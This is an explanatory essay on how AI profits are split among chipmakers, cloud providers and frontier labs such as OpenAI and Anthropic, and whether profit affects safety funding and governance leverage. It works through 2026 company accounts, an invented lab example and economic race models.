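# How the distribution of AI profits bears on safety funding and governance leverage

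## The argument and the terms it uses

An advanced AI model needs specialised chips, data centres to run them in, and a company that knows how to train the model. Different firms usually provide each of these and pay one another for the parts they lack. According to a common argument in AI policy, chipmakers and cloud providers keep most of the profit from AI, while the companies that build the most capable models lose money. As a result, the argument goes, the people closest to the technology's dangers lack the means to reduce them, and the firms that sell equipment to these companies gain a large say over the rules.

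This argument combines claims about accounting, how managers behave under pressure, and politics. A reader can accept some of them and reject others. Several of the argument's terms (profit, loss, safety, power) have more than one meaning.

### Who pays whom

When a law firm subscribes to an AI assistant, its fee goes to a frontier lab, a company or division of one that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), the labs' largest costs are top talent and compute, the computing power that trains and runs the models. Labs lease much of their compute from cloud providers, the largest of which, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. These leases, called compute commitments, often run for years, and the lab may owe the money whether or not it uses the machines.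 Cloud providers buy chips from chipmakers. Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them. Chipmakers and cloud providers together are called upstream firms.

The industry is usually divided differently. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026), a discussion paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes infrastructure, foundation models and applications, and *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) does much the same. Both treat infrastructure as a single layer, which is too coarse for a question about profit. A cloud provider's largest purchase is a chipmaker's sale, so upstream firms do not always prosper together. Semafor's *Big Tech spending soars* describes a Bank of America chart in which cash is growing at makers of processors and memory chips and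 shrinking at the big technology companies that buy from them.

The layers do not always correspond to separate companies. Google designs chips, runs a cloud business and owns a frontier lab, and Amazon designs chips and leases out compute. Suppliers also buy stakes in the labs they supply, so some of what a lab pays its supplier is money the supplier invested in it. When a lab is part of a conglomerate, as at Google and Meta, the parent does not disclose what the AI unit earns or loses. An investor-funded lab pays for its work mainly with outside capital and its own sales. OpenAI and Anthropic are the leading examples, and most of the argument is about them.

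### One company, four results

Whether a company "loses money" depends on which line of its accounts you read. Dunlin, a company invented for this example, trains a model and sells access to it.

In one year Dunlin makes $100 million in sales. It spends $45 million on leased compute and $35 million on staff and everything else. It also buys $60 million of servers. Because the servers should last six years, its accountants count a sixth of the price, $10 million, as an expense this year. Running costs therefore come to $90 million. Some customers pay early, so Dunlin collects $120 million in cash, $20 million of it for service it will provide next year.

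There is one more item. Some time ago Dunlin borrowed $50 million by selling convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later swap for shares. Investors have since warmed to the company, and the shares due to the noteholders are now worth $200 million. Under the accounting treatment common for such notes, Dunlin records the $150 million increase as a loss, although no money leaves its bank account. Leaving out interest and tax, the year looks like this:

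| Measure | How Dunlin gets there ($ million) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit: sales minus the costs of running the business | 100 − 90 | +10 |
| Net result: operating profit after financing and revaluations | 10 − 150 | −140 |
| Operating cash flow: cash in minus cash out for running the business | 120 − 80 | +40 |
| Free cash flow: the same, after buying equipment | 40 − 60 | −20 |

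All four results are correct. A headline about a $140 million loss would be accurate, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether Dunlin can afford ten more safety researchers, because the loss came from investors' enthusiasm. Anthropic's very large net loss for the first half of 2026 is a similar case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it to revalued notes, in a period when the lab's cash flow was positive. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) cites the same net loss and concludes that the company badly needs paying customers. It may well need them, but the net loss is weak evidence of that.

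Operating profit can also mislead. If Dunlin's servers wear out or become outdated in three years instead of six, the yearly charge doubles to $20 million and the operating profit disappears, even though cash is unchanged. Gertz and Kilcrease raise this worry about data centres in general, because chip designers release better products every year or so.

Rent, in the economist's sense, is profit above what a firm would need to stay in the business, and it usually comes from scarcity or a lack of competitors. Suppose Dunlin's investors have put in $200 million and could earn 8 percent, or $16 million, on a comparable investment. Dunlin's $10 million operating profit is less than they need, so it earns no rent. Its cloud provider may still earn some. If supplying Dunlin's compute costs the provider $25 million, including an ordinary return for its own investors, and chips are so scarce that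 it can charge $45 million, the remaining $20 million is rent. At $25 million, Dunlin would have made an operating profit of $30 million, but it still makes $10 million at the higher price. A supplier can therefore collect large rents from a lab that makes an operating profit, and evidence about the supplier's margins is not enough to determine the lab's financial condition.

### The five premises

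With those terms in hand the argument comes apart into five claims.

1. Rents from AI go mainly to upstream firms.
2. Frontier labs run at a loss.
3. Firms that lose money must earn quickly, and they will cut what does not sell.
4. Only profitable firms can sustain safety investment.
5. Profit gives upstream firms leverage over compute policy, the rules on who may buy, build and use computing power.

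The conclusion that safety work is underfunded rests on premises 2, 3 and 4, and could be true even if chipmakers earned only an ordinary return. The conclusion about power over policy rests on premises 1 and 5, and could be true even if every lab made money. People who make the argument tend to present it as one chain, so refuting any premise looks more damaging than it is, and good evidence for one conclusion makes the other seem more credible.

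The argument that AI rents go to upstream firms is standard industrial economics. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, describe the labs as caught between customers who can switch providers immediately and suppliers who each hold a monopoly in their own layer. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026) adds that the big cloud companies can profit whichever model a business picks, an advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic lack. The doubts are mostly about whether this will last. Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, distinguishes the labs' current finances from who captures value in the long run, and notes that labs can sell finished products as well as raw models, which could let them lock customers in. Kshirsagar and Chen also expect market power to settle in applications, because they think models are becoming a commodity. If they are right,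 today's chip profits reflect which suppliers were scarce during the building phase and are a poor guide to who will profit afterwards.

Whether the labs lose money depends on the measure and the date. Gertz and Kilcrease, writing in May 2026, concluded that models probably did not cover their research and running costs. A new model costs a great deal to develop, and within months a better rival and a free model of similar quality erode what its owner can charge for it. The National Memo's *Money Still Not There For Big AI Companies* compares the situation to a railway boom in which steelmakers and track-layers prosper while the railways go broke. The analogy works only if the railways never fill their trains, and Anthropic's filing has since complicated it.

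The claim about urgency assumes that losing money leaves a firm short of time, but for many firms the two are only loosely connected. Dunlin could run an operating loss for five years without hurry if its investors had already provided the cash and expected to wait. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a critique of the large technology companies, observes that deep pockets allow them to absorb short-term losses. Urgency arises when a bill falls due before the money to pay it arrives, and a compute commitment can create such a bill.

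One unprofitable lab that kept a serious safety programme going for years would disprove the literal claim that only profitable firms can sustain safety investment. A more defensible version is that safety budgets at unprofitable firms are fragile and will be cut in the first hard year. That is harder to test, because one has to wait for a hard year.

The claim about leverage assumes that upstream firms' power comes from profit, but it might come from scarcity instead. A chipmaker with thin margins would still have influence if nobody else could make its product.

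### Having the money and having a reason to spend it

Two of these claims are easy to confuse because both end with less safety work. One is that loss-making firms cut what does not sell, and the other is that only profitable firms can sustain safety work. But they describe different problems. A lab might want to test its models more thoroughly but lack the money, or it might have billions in the bank but see no return on testing. More profit solves only the lack of money.

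*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) shows how a company can have a reason to spend on safety that does not depend on its wealth. The paper models one company that provides an AI model and several firms that build on it, such as competing travel agencies with chatbots. An accident, such as a chatbot giving unqualified advice, damages the agency's reputation or leads to a fine, and the provider bears none of that directly. The formula for the provider's profit leaves out how much money it already has and includes only the access fees it collects, minus what it spends on running the model and on safety. The provider therefore has a reason to spend on safety only to the extent that a safer model brings in more fees.

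Customers differ a good deal in how much commercial reason they give a lab to make its models safe. Gertz and Kilcrease expect large businesses, especially in regulated industries, to be cautious buyers who reward reliable products, and governments to be more cautious still. Consumers ask for less, partly because they cannot judge the product and partly because much of the harm would fall on other people. When a lab keeps a model for its own use, it has no outside customer to satisfy. Commercial pressure can therefore encourage some safety work, since a lab desperate for sales to banks has a reason to work on whatever banks check. But banks will not necessarily check whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and Gertz and Kilcrease doubt that business buyers can make much use of the safety documents that labs publish.

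A company's legal form can also supply a reason. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, states that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of responsible AI development. This is the company's own description of its duty, and it doesn't specify how much weight each consideration gets. In the CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while conceding that capability could outpace safety.

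A lab's capacity to do safety research depends on its compute as well as its money. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides a fixed stock of compute among serving customers, building stronger models, and safety research. When every chip is in use, giving more compute to safety leaves less for customers or for the next model. In the short run, a profitable lab with no spare chips faces the same choice as an unprofitable one, though profit will help it lease more chips later.

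### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff and compute used to make AI systems less dangerous. Most of it goes to alignment research, testing, safeguards and security. Alignment research aims to make models pursue what their developers and users intend, and includes interpretability, the study of why a model acts as it does. Testing covers experiments on whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and access for outside evaluators. Safeguards are the protections around a model in use, such as filters that block dangerous requests and staff who investigate abuse. Security protects the model from theft and keeps it inside the systems where it is supposed to work.

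Withholding a finished model also costs a lab money in lost sales. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026, citing the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. Safety budgets don't include these lost sales, so counting only spending will understate what some decisions cost.

Work that also improves the product is harder to classify. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its user never wanted, but it also turned text predictors into assistants people would pay for. An abuse filter may stop a criminal, and it also spares the company lawsuits and bad press. Security against spies protects the public from the dangers of a stolen model and also protects the lab's trade secrets. Tests for dangerous abilities also measure how capable a model is. A lab that wanted to look generous could count all of this work as safety spending, while a critic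 could exclude all of it.

A useful test of sacrifice is whether the lab would have paid for the work if there had been no danger. Instruction training counts as a contribution to safety but isn't evidence of sacrifice, because any lab with customers would do it. Labs have less commercial reason, at least for now, to research whether a model is concealing its aims. Most projects are somewhere in between, and outsiders have trouble placing them. Gan notes that a cloud provider can tell whether a customer's machines are training a model or running one, but that separating safety research from capability research is harder. Pledges and proposals also use different units, so a lab could meet one standard and miss another. OpenAI promised in 2023 to devote a share of its compute to aligning superintelligent systems, whereas Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 for a share of research budgets to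 go to safety and ethical use.

### Three kinds of leverage

Governance leverage is the ability to shape the rules on AI or the conduct of another AI company. In the argument about upstream profits, it usually means the leverage firms have over governments. A company can lobby, fund campaigns, promise to build a data centre in a legislator's district, or become so important that officials hesitate to let it fail. The AI Now Institute accuses the large technology companies of bending law and political processes in their favour. Profit helps with lobbying, though a loss-making lab with plenty of investors' money can also hire lobbyists.

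Suppliers can also have leverage over labs. A cloud provider decides who gets scarce machines and on what terms, and one that owns part of a lab may also have shareholder rights. In principle, a provider could insist on safety tests as a condition of service, but it could equally insist on faster growth.

Governments can also act through the few large companies that supply chips and computing power, which is much easier than supervising everyone who might train a dangerous model. Export controls on chips work this way, and so would know-your-customer checks, which would require cloud providers to verify who is leasing their machines and for what purpose. Gertz and Kilcrease recommend attaching basic safety and security conditions to approvals for AI infrastructure. Although critics worry about concentration among the upstream firms, it makes this approach practical.

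Market concentration can also undermine government leverage. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that if any layer of the industry moves towards monopoly, a provider may become too big to fail, and the government may lose the power to impose conditions on it. They also note that a government buying AI for military or police work may push a company to loosen its safeguards.

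## Which firms earned profits and which made losses by late 2026

Company accounts provide a direct test of two premises: that rents from AI go mainly to upstream firms and that frontier labs run at a loss. But some companies disclose more than others. Nvidia publishes full results every quarter, while the cloud companies report on units that combine AI with older businesses. Anthropic disclosed its accounts in October 2026, and outsiders have seen OpenAI's only through leaks.

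### Nvidia and the cloud companies

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion on sales of $115.8 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales. Data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion of those sales. The quarter before, Nvidia made an operating profit of $63.7 billion on sales of $96.2 billion.

Almost all of this profit is rent, meaning profit above the ordinary return investors require. Four such quarters would total $310 billion. If Nvidia's investors required 10 percent a year, they would need about $3.1 trillion invested in the business for that to be an ordinary return, and a company that designs chips and pays others to manufacture them needs far less. Some of the profit is a reward for past bets on designs that might have failed, so the rent would be slightly smaller under a strict accounting.

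The cloud companies' AI profits are harder to judge because Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet include them in the results of cloud units that also sell ordinary storage and computing. Axios' *We still don't know how, or if, AI makes money* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, operating margins were 39 percent at Amazon Web Services, 41 percent at Microsoft's Intelligent Cloud unit and 35.6 percent at Google Cloud, whose margin had been 20.7 percent a year earlier. These are large profits, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of them came from AI. Rishi Jaluria, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, told Axios that the cloud companies' margins on AI are well below those on their traditional business.

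Timing may also make these margins look better than they are. Together with Meta and Oracle, the three companies are spending roughly $800 billion this year on the AI build-out, and accountants will spread most of that cost over later years, as they did with Dunlin's servers. Alphabet's executives have warned that expensive new capacity will weigh on cloud margins, and Amazon's executives played down how long their own cloud margins would last. A cloud unit could report a 40 percent margin today and still earn a poor return on its owner's investment in data centres, so the margin alone does not show that the unit earns economic rent.

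Much of the cloud companies' expected income also depends on the labs. Stephen Bersey, an analyst at HSBC, estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the unfilled AI orders at Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. If the labs kept losing money until investors stopped funding them, the cloud companies would lose a large part of the profit they expect.

### OpenAI

OpenAI made an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, on revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. The company is private and does not publish accounts, so these figures come from a leak that the writer Ed Zitron reported and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, restates them.

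Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier and one of its investors. That is more than OpenAI collected from all its customers that year. Microsoft's profit on the arrangement was surely much smaller, since it had to pay for the chips, buildings and electricity, but this is about the clearest case in the accounts of a lab's money going to its suppliers.

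OpenAI's net loss was much larger, at $60.4 billion. The difference from its operating loss comes from roughly $40 billion of charges, which Cape Fear Advisors interprets as the result of revaluing convertible instruments, which also caused Dunlin's $140 million loss.

OpenAI had revenue of about $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about −122 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, which relies on reporting by The Information. That would be a loss of around $7 billion, up from an average of a little over $5 billion a quarter in 2025, though the loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.60 to $1.22. I trust these newer figures less because nobody has audited them and OpenAI may have defined operating margin differently in its annual accounts.

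### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 gives far more detail. It is the company's own document, and Anthropic states on the cover that no regulator has judged its accuracy. A week later the company amended it to add third-quarter results. The interim accounts in that amendment are unaudited (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

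Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.29 billion, about fourteen times the figure for a year earlier. Compute and infrastructure cost about $8.9 billion, by the count in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026), or 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. Whether Anthropic made money in those six months depends on the measure:

| Measure, January to June 2026 | Result ($ billion) | Per dollar of revenue |
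|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | +3.93 | +24 cents |
| Free cash flow | +3.45 | +21 cents |
| Adjusted operating profit (Anthropic's own measure) | +1.62 | +10 cents |
| Operating result | −0.69 | −4 cents |
| Net result | −80.7 | −$4.95 |

The cash figures come from *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026). Tully was surprised that the company had spent only $482 million on equipment. Anthropic leases most of its computers, so their cost appears mainly as a running expense, and its free cash flow is close to its operating cash flow. It also pays staff partly in shares, which count as an expense but use no cash. That is one reason a lab can report an operating loss for the half-year and still end it with more cash than it started with, before counting money from investors.

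TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026) reports that $72.4 billion of the net loss, about 90 percent, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments. Without the revaluation, Anthropic still had a net loss of about $8.3 billion, or 51 cents per dollar of revenue, so dismissing the whole net loss as an accounting quirk goes a little too far. Roughly $7.6 billion of that $8.3 billion was not operating loss and must belong to other items below the operating line.

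The revaluation also made the holders of the notes richer. One holder is Amazon, which had $6.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible debt and is also one of its main compute suppliers. Some of a lab's apparent loss is therefore a supplier's gain, though only on paper until the supplier sells.

### One profitable quarter and what "adjusted" leaves out

Anthropic went from an operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 to an operating profit in the second, its only one so far that year. Subtracting the second quarter from the half-year total gives a first-quarter operating loss of about $1.7 billion on revenue of $4.7 billion, or 35 cents per dollar of revenue. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, or 8 cents per dollar. CNA's *Anthropic's quarterly loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives a net loss of $66.3 billion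 for the same quarter. That was the company's worst net result so far in 2026, and it happened because investors had become much keener on the company.

That profit came much earlier than projected. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported internal projections that Anthropic would break even in 2028 and OpenAI would make its first profit in 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic Seen Turning Profitable Two Years Ahead Of OpenAI*. One profitable quarter is less than a break-even year, but the forecast proved far off in less than a year, which is a reason to be careful with all long-range projections of lab finances, including pessimistic ones about OpenAI.

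Anthropic's profit did not last into the third quarter, when revenue rose to $16.96 billion but the company had an operating loss of $567 million, about 3 cents per dollar of revenue. It attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity.

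Anthropic remained profitable on the adjusted figures it prefers. Its adjusted operating profit rose from $2.2 billion in the second quarter to $2.5 billion in the third, while its adjusted margin fell from 19 to 15 percent. The adjusted figures leave out stock-based pay and the donation-matching charge, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). They exceeded the ordinary operating result by about $1.2 billion in the second quarter and $3.1 billion in the third.

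The items that Anthropic leaves out grew by nearly $2 billion, more than the whole swing from profit to loss. Expensive compute shrank the margin, but headlines that blamed the loss on compute alone omitted the donation charge, without which Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Neither stock pay nor the donation charge uses cash, so the adjusted figure is a reasonable guide to whether the lab can pay its bills. It is a poor guide to whether the business makes money, because staff accept shares in place of wages and existing shareholders bear the cost through a smaller ownership share. *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* (Dina, 2026) reported that, before the filing appeared, Bloomberg had described the excluded costs as exceptional or one-time items. That may fit the donation charge, but stock pay recurs every quarter.

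The short-term compute matters for the premise about rents too. It made up about half of the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the quarter, a figure given in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). Anthropic says its customers want more than its machines can supply, and that it expects to use even more short-term compute in the near future. Dunlin was in much the same position with its cloud provider. Scarcity plausibly explains a good part of the premium, but how much of it is rent is unknown, since suppliers also take a risk by keeping machines free for short contracts.

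### The November listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). About $79.4 billion of that goes to Anthropic and the rest to the founders (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The banks have an option to buy another 147 million shares, which could lift the total to $93.5 billion (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). Investors valued the company at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price and about $2 trillion at the opening price of $111.50.

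None of this money is profit or changes the operating result, but it lets Anthropic operate longer without making a profit. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, but now comes the hard part*, expects the company to have roughly $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, against spending commitments of about $900 billion over many years. He also writes that Anthropic has covered much of its compute bill by selling stakes to suppliers such as Amazon and Alphabet and by raising money from other investors. This is a fair description of the company's history, but it is less accurate for the first half of 2026, when the business itself brought in more cash than it used.

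Nvidia was to buy $10 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private placement connected with its IPO, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Alphabet and Amazon already owned large stakes. If profits move from chips and data centres to models, these suppliers will collect part of them as shareholders.

### Does each model pay for itself?

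Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both defended their companies' losses by saying that each model earns back what it cost and that the losses come from building the next one. Suppose, for example, that Dunlin spends $50 million developing its first model. The next year, the model brings in $150 million and costs $50 million to run, leaving a gross profit of $100 million, twice its development cost. Dunlin also spends $300 million that year developing a successor, so it reports a loss of $200 million even though its first model was profitable.

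Let *C* be the cost of developing one generation of models, *r* the gross profit that generation earns per dollar of *C*, and *g* the ratio of the next generation's cost to *C*. Ignoring other overheads, a lab's profit in a year when it sells one generation and builds the next is (*r* − *g*) × *C*. For Dunlin, *r* is 2 and *g* is 6. Altman and Amodei claim that *r* is above 1 but below *g*. If they are right, a lab could become profitable by letting its development budget grow more slowly, as long as customers did not leave for a better rival. If *r* is below 1, a lab will lose money even if it keeps its development budget steady.

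*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates whether OpenAI made a profit on GPT-5, its flagship from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not publish figures for single models, so the paper treats everything the company sold in those four months as one bundle. It estimates $6 billion of revenue and $4 billion of compute to run the models, which leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, or roughly 30 percent of revenue. Staff, marketing and administration took nearly all of that. OpenAI also owed Microsoft about a fifth of its revenue under a separate deal, which probably pushed the bundle into a loss.

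They compared the $2 billion with the cost of development, counting only the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. On those numbers, *r* is about 0.4, and GPT-5 did not pay for itself.

This estimate depends on several judgement calls. Sevilla and colleagues admit that research can't be cleanly assigned to one model, because work on GPT-5 also helps its successors and some of it grew out of earlier models. Counting only four months of spending was generous to OpenAI. Their gross profit figure also deducts the cost of serving free ChatGPT users. According to a press report they cite, OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on running models in 2025, of which about $4.5 billion was for paying users. With revenue of $13.1 billion, the gross margin is about two thirds if only the cost of serving paying users is counted. A lab that treats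 serving free users as an advertising expense will report a much higher margin than one that treats it as a cost of the product, and either choice is defensible.

The larger problem for GPT-5 was that within three months Google released a model that arguably surpassed it. Sevilla and colleagues compare frontier models to infrastructure that wears out very fast. Anthropic also relies on new models, and those less than six months old brought in more than 80 percent of its third-quarter revenue (Lorica 2026, *Anthropic's IPO*).

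Anthropic's figures support the claim better than OpenAI's do. Lorica notes that Anthropic's second-quarter operating profit of 8 cents per dollar of revenue is calculated after the costs of both training new models and serving customers. By the rule above, a lab that makes an operating profit has *r* greater than *g*. If its development spending is also growing, *g* is above 1, so its current models must have earned back more than they cost. Anthropic's development spending was probably growing, since its total spending on compute rose from roughly $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second, though more of the increase may have gone to serving customers than to research. A quarter is also a short period to judge by, and Anthropic made a loss in the next one.

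Anthropic's gross margin gives indirect evidence of how its compute was divided between serving customers and other uses. Dina relays a September Financial Times report that the margin was above 80 percent, before training costs and before the share of revenue Anthropic pays to partners such as Amazon. That would put the cost of serving customers below 20 cents per dollar of revenue. All compute and infrastructure cost 48 cents per dollar in the second quarter, so if the margin applies to that period, more than half of the spending went on something other than serving customers, presumably in large part on research and training. The payments to partners that the margin excludes could be substantial, since marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft accounted for 48 percent of Anthropic's first-half revenue, by Lorica's reading of the filing.

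A falling cost of serving customers does not guarantee a good margin. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth. Anthropic's sales per dollar spent on compute and infrastructure had risen from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. They fell to $1.72 in the third, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

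### Labs inside larger companies

Outsiders cannot check whether Google DeepMind, Meta's lab or SpaceX's xAI loses money, because their parent companies publish no separate results for them.

Their parents' accounts are a poor substitute. Meta has no cloud business and uses AI mostly to improve its existing products, so any benefit from its lab's work appears as advertising revenue. Its operating margin fell by more than 12 points in a year, to 31 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributed much of the drop to legal expenses and severance pay. Without them, the margin would still have fallen from 43 to 36.8 percent, but Meta does not say how much of that smaller drop its lab caused.

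DeepMind's profit is hard to measure because its models help Alphabet sell cloud services and search advertising, and no market price exists for what it provides to the rest of the company. SpaceX runs an AI lab and also supplies infrastructure to Anthropic, so a single profit or loss figure for all its AI work would mix the lab's costs with income from supplying Anthropic.

AI labs owned by larger companies probably cost more than they bring in directly, given how much a new model costs to develop. But they are cost centres, like a drug company's research department. The parent company decides how much to spend and can cover the expense for as long as the rest of its business does well.

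### Where the two premises stand

The operating result per dollar of revenue is the fairest measure to compare companies on, since it leaves out revaluations and includes stock pay:

| Company or unit | Period | Operating result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to 25 October 2026 | +67 cents |
| Microsoft Intelligent Cloud | Second quarter of 2026 | +41 cents |
| Amazon Web Services | Second quarter of 2026 | +39 cents |
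| Google Cloud | Second quarter of 2026 | +36 cents |
| Anthropic | First nine months of 2026 | −4 cents |
| OpenAI | 2025 | −$1.60 |

The premise that rents go mainly to upstream firms clearly holds for Nvidia, whose operating profit in one quarter was more than twice Anthropic's revenue for nine months. I think it is unproven for the cloud companies. Their cloud units are very profitable, but it will take several years to see how much of the profit comes from AI and whether it will cover the cost of the new data centres.

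The claim that frontier labs lose money mostly describes OpenAI, which had a large loss on the latest figures available. Anthropic had a net loss, which is a poor guide to how its business is doing, and a narrow operating loss over nine months. But it did not lose money in the second quarter, or in the first half on the cash measures that determine whether a company can pay its staff.

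## Whether more profit leads to more safety: economic models

Suppose a frontier lab moves from loss to profit, as Anthropic did for one quarter in 2026, and has an extra $100 million. It could hire safety researchers, lease compute to train its next model, cut prices, pay shareholders or keep the money. If it already does as much safety work as it thinks worthwhile, it will put the money toward whatever it values next, which for a lab in a race is usually speed. Those who argue that only profitable firms can sustain safety investment assume instead that much of the money would go to safety.

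### What companies do with spare cash

Michael Jensen argued in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986) that managers tend to spend free cash flow on making the company bigger instead of returning it to shareholders. His main example was the oil industry, which kept drilling after the price rises of the 1970s even when exploration was no longer profitable. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital. This is narrower than the accounting measure in Dunlin's table, which subtracts only equipment purchases. By Jensen's definition, Anthropic may have had no free cash flow in the first half of 2026, even if its cash statement showed some, because a lab that cannot supply all the compute its customers want still has profitable uses for all its cash.

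Management researchers call spare money "slack" and view it more favorably. Waddock and Graves, in *The Corporate Social Performance–Financial Performance Link* (1997), compared ratings of large US companies' social conduct with their profits. More profitable companies tended to have better ratings afterwards, but better ratings also preceded higher profits. Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes pooled 52 studies in *Corporate Social and Financial Performance* (2003) and also found a positive link that ran both ways.

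A correlation of that kind can't show whether money causes good conduct. *Financial Constraints on Corporate Goodness* (Hong, Kubik and Scheinkman, 2012) came closer by studying the internet bubble of the late 1990s, when companies that had been short of capital could suddenly raise it easily. Their social ratings temporarily rose relative to those of companies that had never been short, which supports the idea that some firms would behave better if they could afford to. *Do Managers Do Good with Other People's Money?* (Cheng, Hong and Shue, 2013) examined a 2003 tax cut that made dividends worth more to managers who owned shares. Companies where those managers held a moderate stake then cut back on social spending. The paper concluded that some of the earlier spending was managers indulging themselves at shareholders' expense, as Michael Jensen had described. Safety research that no customer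 pays for looks much like social spending in a company's accounts, so an owner intent on cutting waste could cut it too.

Studies of physical safety are closer to the question. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) found that less profitable US airlines had more accidents and incidents, particularly the smaller carriers. Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016) found that injury rates rose when companies took on debt or lost cash flow, and fell when cash flow improved. This is probably the best evidence that more profit leads to more safety. But airlines and factories mostly know what makes them safer, bear a good part of the cost of an accident themselves, and are not racing for a prize that might go to one company. In those conditions, a firm short of money may well skip maintenance it would rather do. A frontier lab's situation is different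 enough that economists have built separate models for it.

### A race without budgets

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

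If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution takes one step. A team that trims its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a little more risk in the cases it would have won anyway, which are one in *n* when there are *n* teams. The gain and the cost balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

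or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and five teams choose one fifth. The chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters. If that gap is *Δ*, the leader chooses *s* = *Δ* / *e*, up to the maximum of 1, because any more safety would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut corners and overtake. With two teams and the same values as before, the average chance of disaster is two thirds, so knowing more makes the teams less safe.

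The teams have no budgets, and safety slows them down, so profit could affect the result only by changing their capabilities. Money that added equally to everyone's capability would leave the gap *Δ* and the leader's safety unchanged. Money that multiplied everyone's capability would widen the gap and make the leader safer. Money that went only to the runner-up, or otherwise let a trailing lab catch up, would shrink the gap and make the leader less safe, even if the trailing lab were the more careful of the two.

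### Dunlin and Sanderling

We can add budgets by supposing that Dunlin, the invented lab, has a rival called Sanderling and that each has $300 million to divide between speed and safety. Dunlin's chance of winning is its share of the labs' combined spending on speed. If it wins, the chance that its model is safe equals the fraction of its budget spent on safety. Each lab benefits only if it wins with a safe model.

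If both labs split their money evenly between speed and safety, Dunlin wins half the time and its model is safe half the time, so it has a 25 percent chance of winning with a safe model. Moving $50 million from speed to safety lowers its chance of winning to 40 percent but raises its chance of being safe to 67 percent, so its chance of achieving both rises to about 27 percent. Sanderling reasons the same way. Both settle on spending $100 million on speed and $200 million on safety, since neither can gain by changing its split alone.

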